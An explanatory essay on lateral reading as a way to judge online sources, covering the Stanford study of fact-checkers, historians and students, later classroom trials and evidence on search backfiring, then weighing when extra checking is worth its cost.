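Many organisations describe themselves online as neutral when they are not, so a reader who stays on their pages is relying on what they say about themselves. To avoid this, professional fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar page almost at once and open new tabs to see what others say about its source. Wineburg and McGrew named this "lateral reading" because the tabs sit side by side at the top of the browser.

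In one study, ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated live websites while thinking aloud. One task was to compare articles on bullying from two groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site to be more reliable, and they left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. Historians often thought both sites were reliable, and 60% of the students preferred the College's.

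References are good evidence only if someone opens them. Seven of the ten historians commented on the College's references, mostly as a reason to trust the article. They saw the names of respected journals, but the ten references also included an online dictionary and two Yahoo News blogs.

In another task, participants had to find out who was behind minimumwage.com, which argued that higher wages would raise prices and eliminate jobs. The site named a research institute as its sponsor, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute. All ten fact-checkers found the firm, in three and a half minutes on average. Six historians found it in about six minutes, and 40% of the students found it in about seven.

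One historian did try to leave the page. She typed the site's name, with a space in the middle, into a search engine and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding the word "conservative" didn't help, so she gave up and went back to reading the site. The fact-checkers searched more carefully and scanned the results before clicking. One skipped the first four results and opened the fifth, which described the institute as a front group.

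The study was small, and Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility of information online* (2017) quotes Wineburg calling the sample "the opposite of a random sample". The fact-checkers were doing their usual work. The researchers also chose websites whose backers were hard to identify from the site itself and gave points for identifying them, so the tasks favoured lateral reading. The large differences still make a strong case for using lateral reading on such sites.

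Later trials suggest that schools and colleges can teach the method. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), high school teachers in one urban district gave six one-hour lessons over three months. The published version reports that these students improved significantly at judging the credibility of online content. It describes the analysis as cluster-randomized, which normally means that classes were randomly assigned to the lessons, but the preprint describes a matched comparison. If the researchers only matched the classes, other differences between them could explain part of the gain. *Lateral reading* (2021) reports that college students also learned to evaluate sources better in an online course without live classes. Neither result shows how often students use the method when nobody is testing them.

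Leaving the page is not enough by itself. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, by Aslett and colleagues, reports experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false articles. Those people were free to search for the story itself, whereas the fact-checkers searched for the organisation behind the page and chose carefully among the results. The experiments therefore don't contradict the teaching trials, but they show that telling people to "look it up" is poor advice if they don't know how to search.

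Lateral reading is also a way to assess a source rather than a particular claim. It helps a reader estimate how often the source is likely to be wrong or misleading, but that doesn't settle whether a given date is correct, whether it appears in a careful newspaper or a lobbying firm's report. To catch an error in a source that deserves its good reputation, the reader still has to check the claim.

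### The case against checking more

Someone who makes 20 five-minute checks a day spends about a fifth of an eight-hour day on them. If 2% of the claims are wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, she finds about one error every three days, after more than five hours of checking. Some of that time would be better spent on the work itself. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that most research on verifying AI output concerns fields such as medicine and law, where errors clearly do harm, and that the cumulative burden of routine checks has received less attention.

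Checking more claims can also make each check less reliable, because people who rarely find errors tend to miss a larger share of them. Someone might catch more errors with 20 careful checks than with 100 quick ones.

Encouraging people to be suspicious can lead them to reject true claims, and rejecting a true claim about a medicine or a storm can do as much harm as believing a false one. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* reports that after 421 people played *Bad News*, a game designed to teach people to recognise misinformation, they recognised slightly fewer real news items than before, and their overall ability to tell real news from false did not significantly improve. The game did not teach them how to check a claim, so the result is a reason to avoid encouraging general distrust, not a reason to avoid checking.

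Trusting a good source is often the best use of limited time. If a railway timetable is wrong about one train in 1,000, a five-minute check that catches 80% of errors saves time on average only if an error would waste more than 100 hours. Missing a train hardly ever wastes that much. The traveller also benefits from other people's checks, since thousands of passengers use the timetable and quickly find out when a train isn't there. Trusting a source is less reasonable when nobody would discover its errors.

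A check that takes almost no effort is worth making when an error could do great harm, even if errors are rare. Suppose a glance at the Loran-C receiver cost a dollar of an officer's time and was certain to reveal a GPS error that would otherwise put the ship aground. The grounding cost about $7 million, so the glance would have been worth making even if such an error occurred only once in seven million glances.
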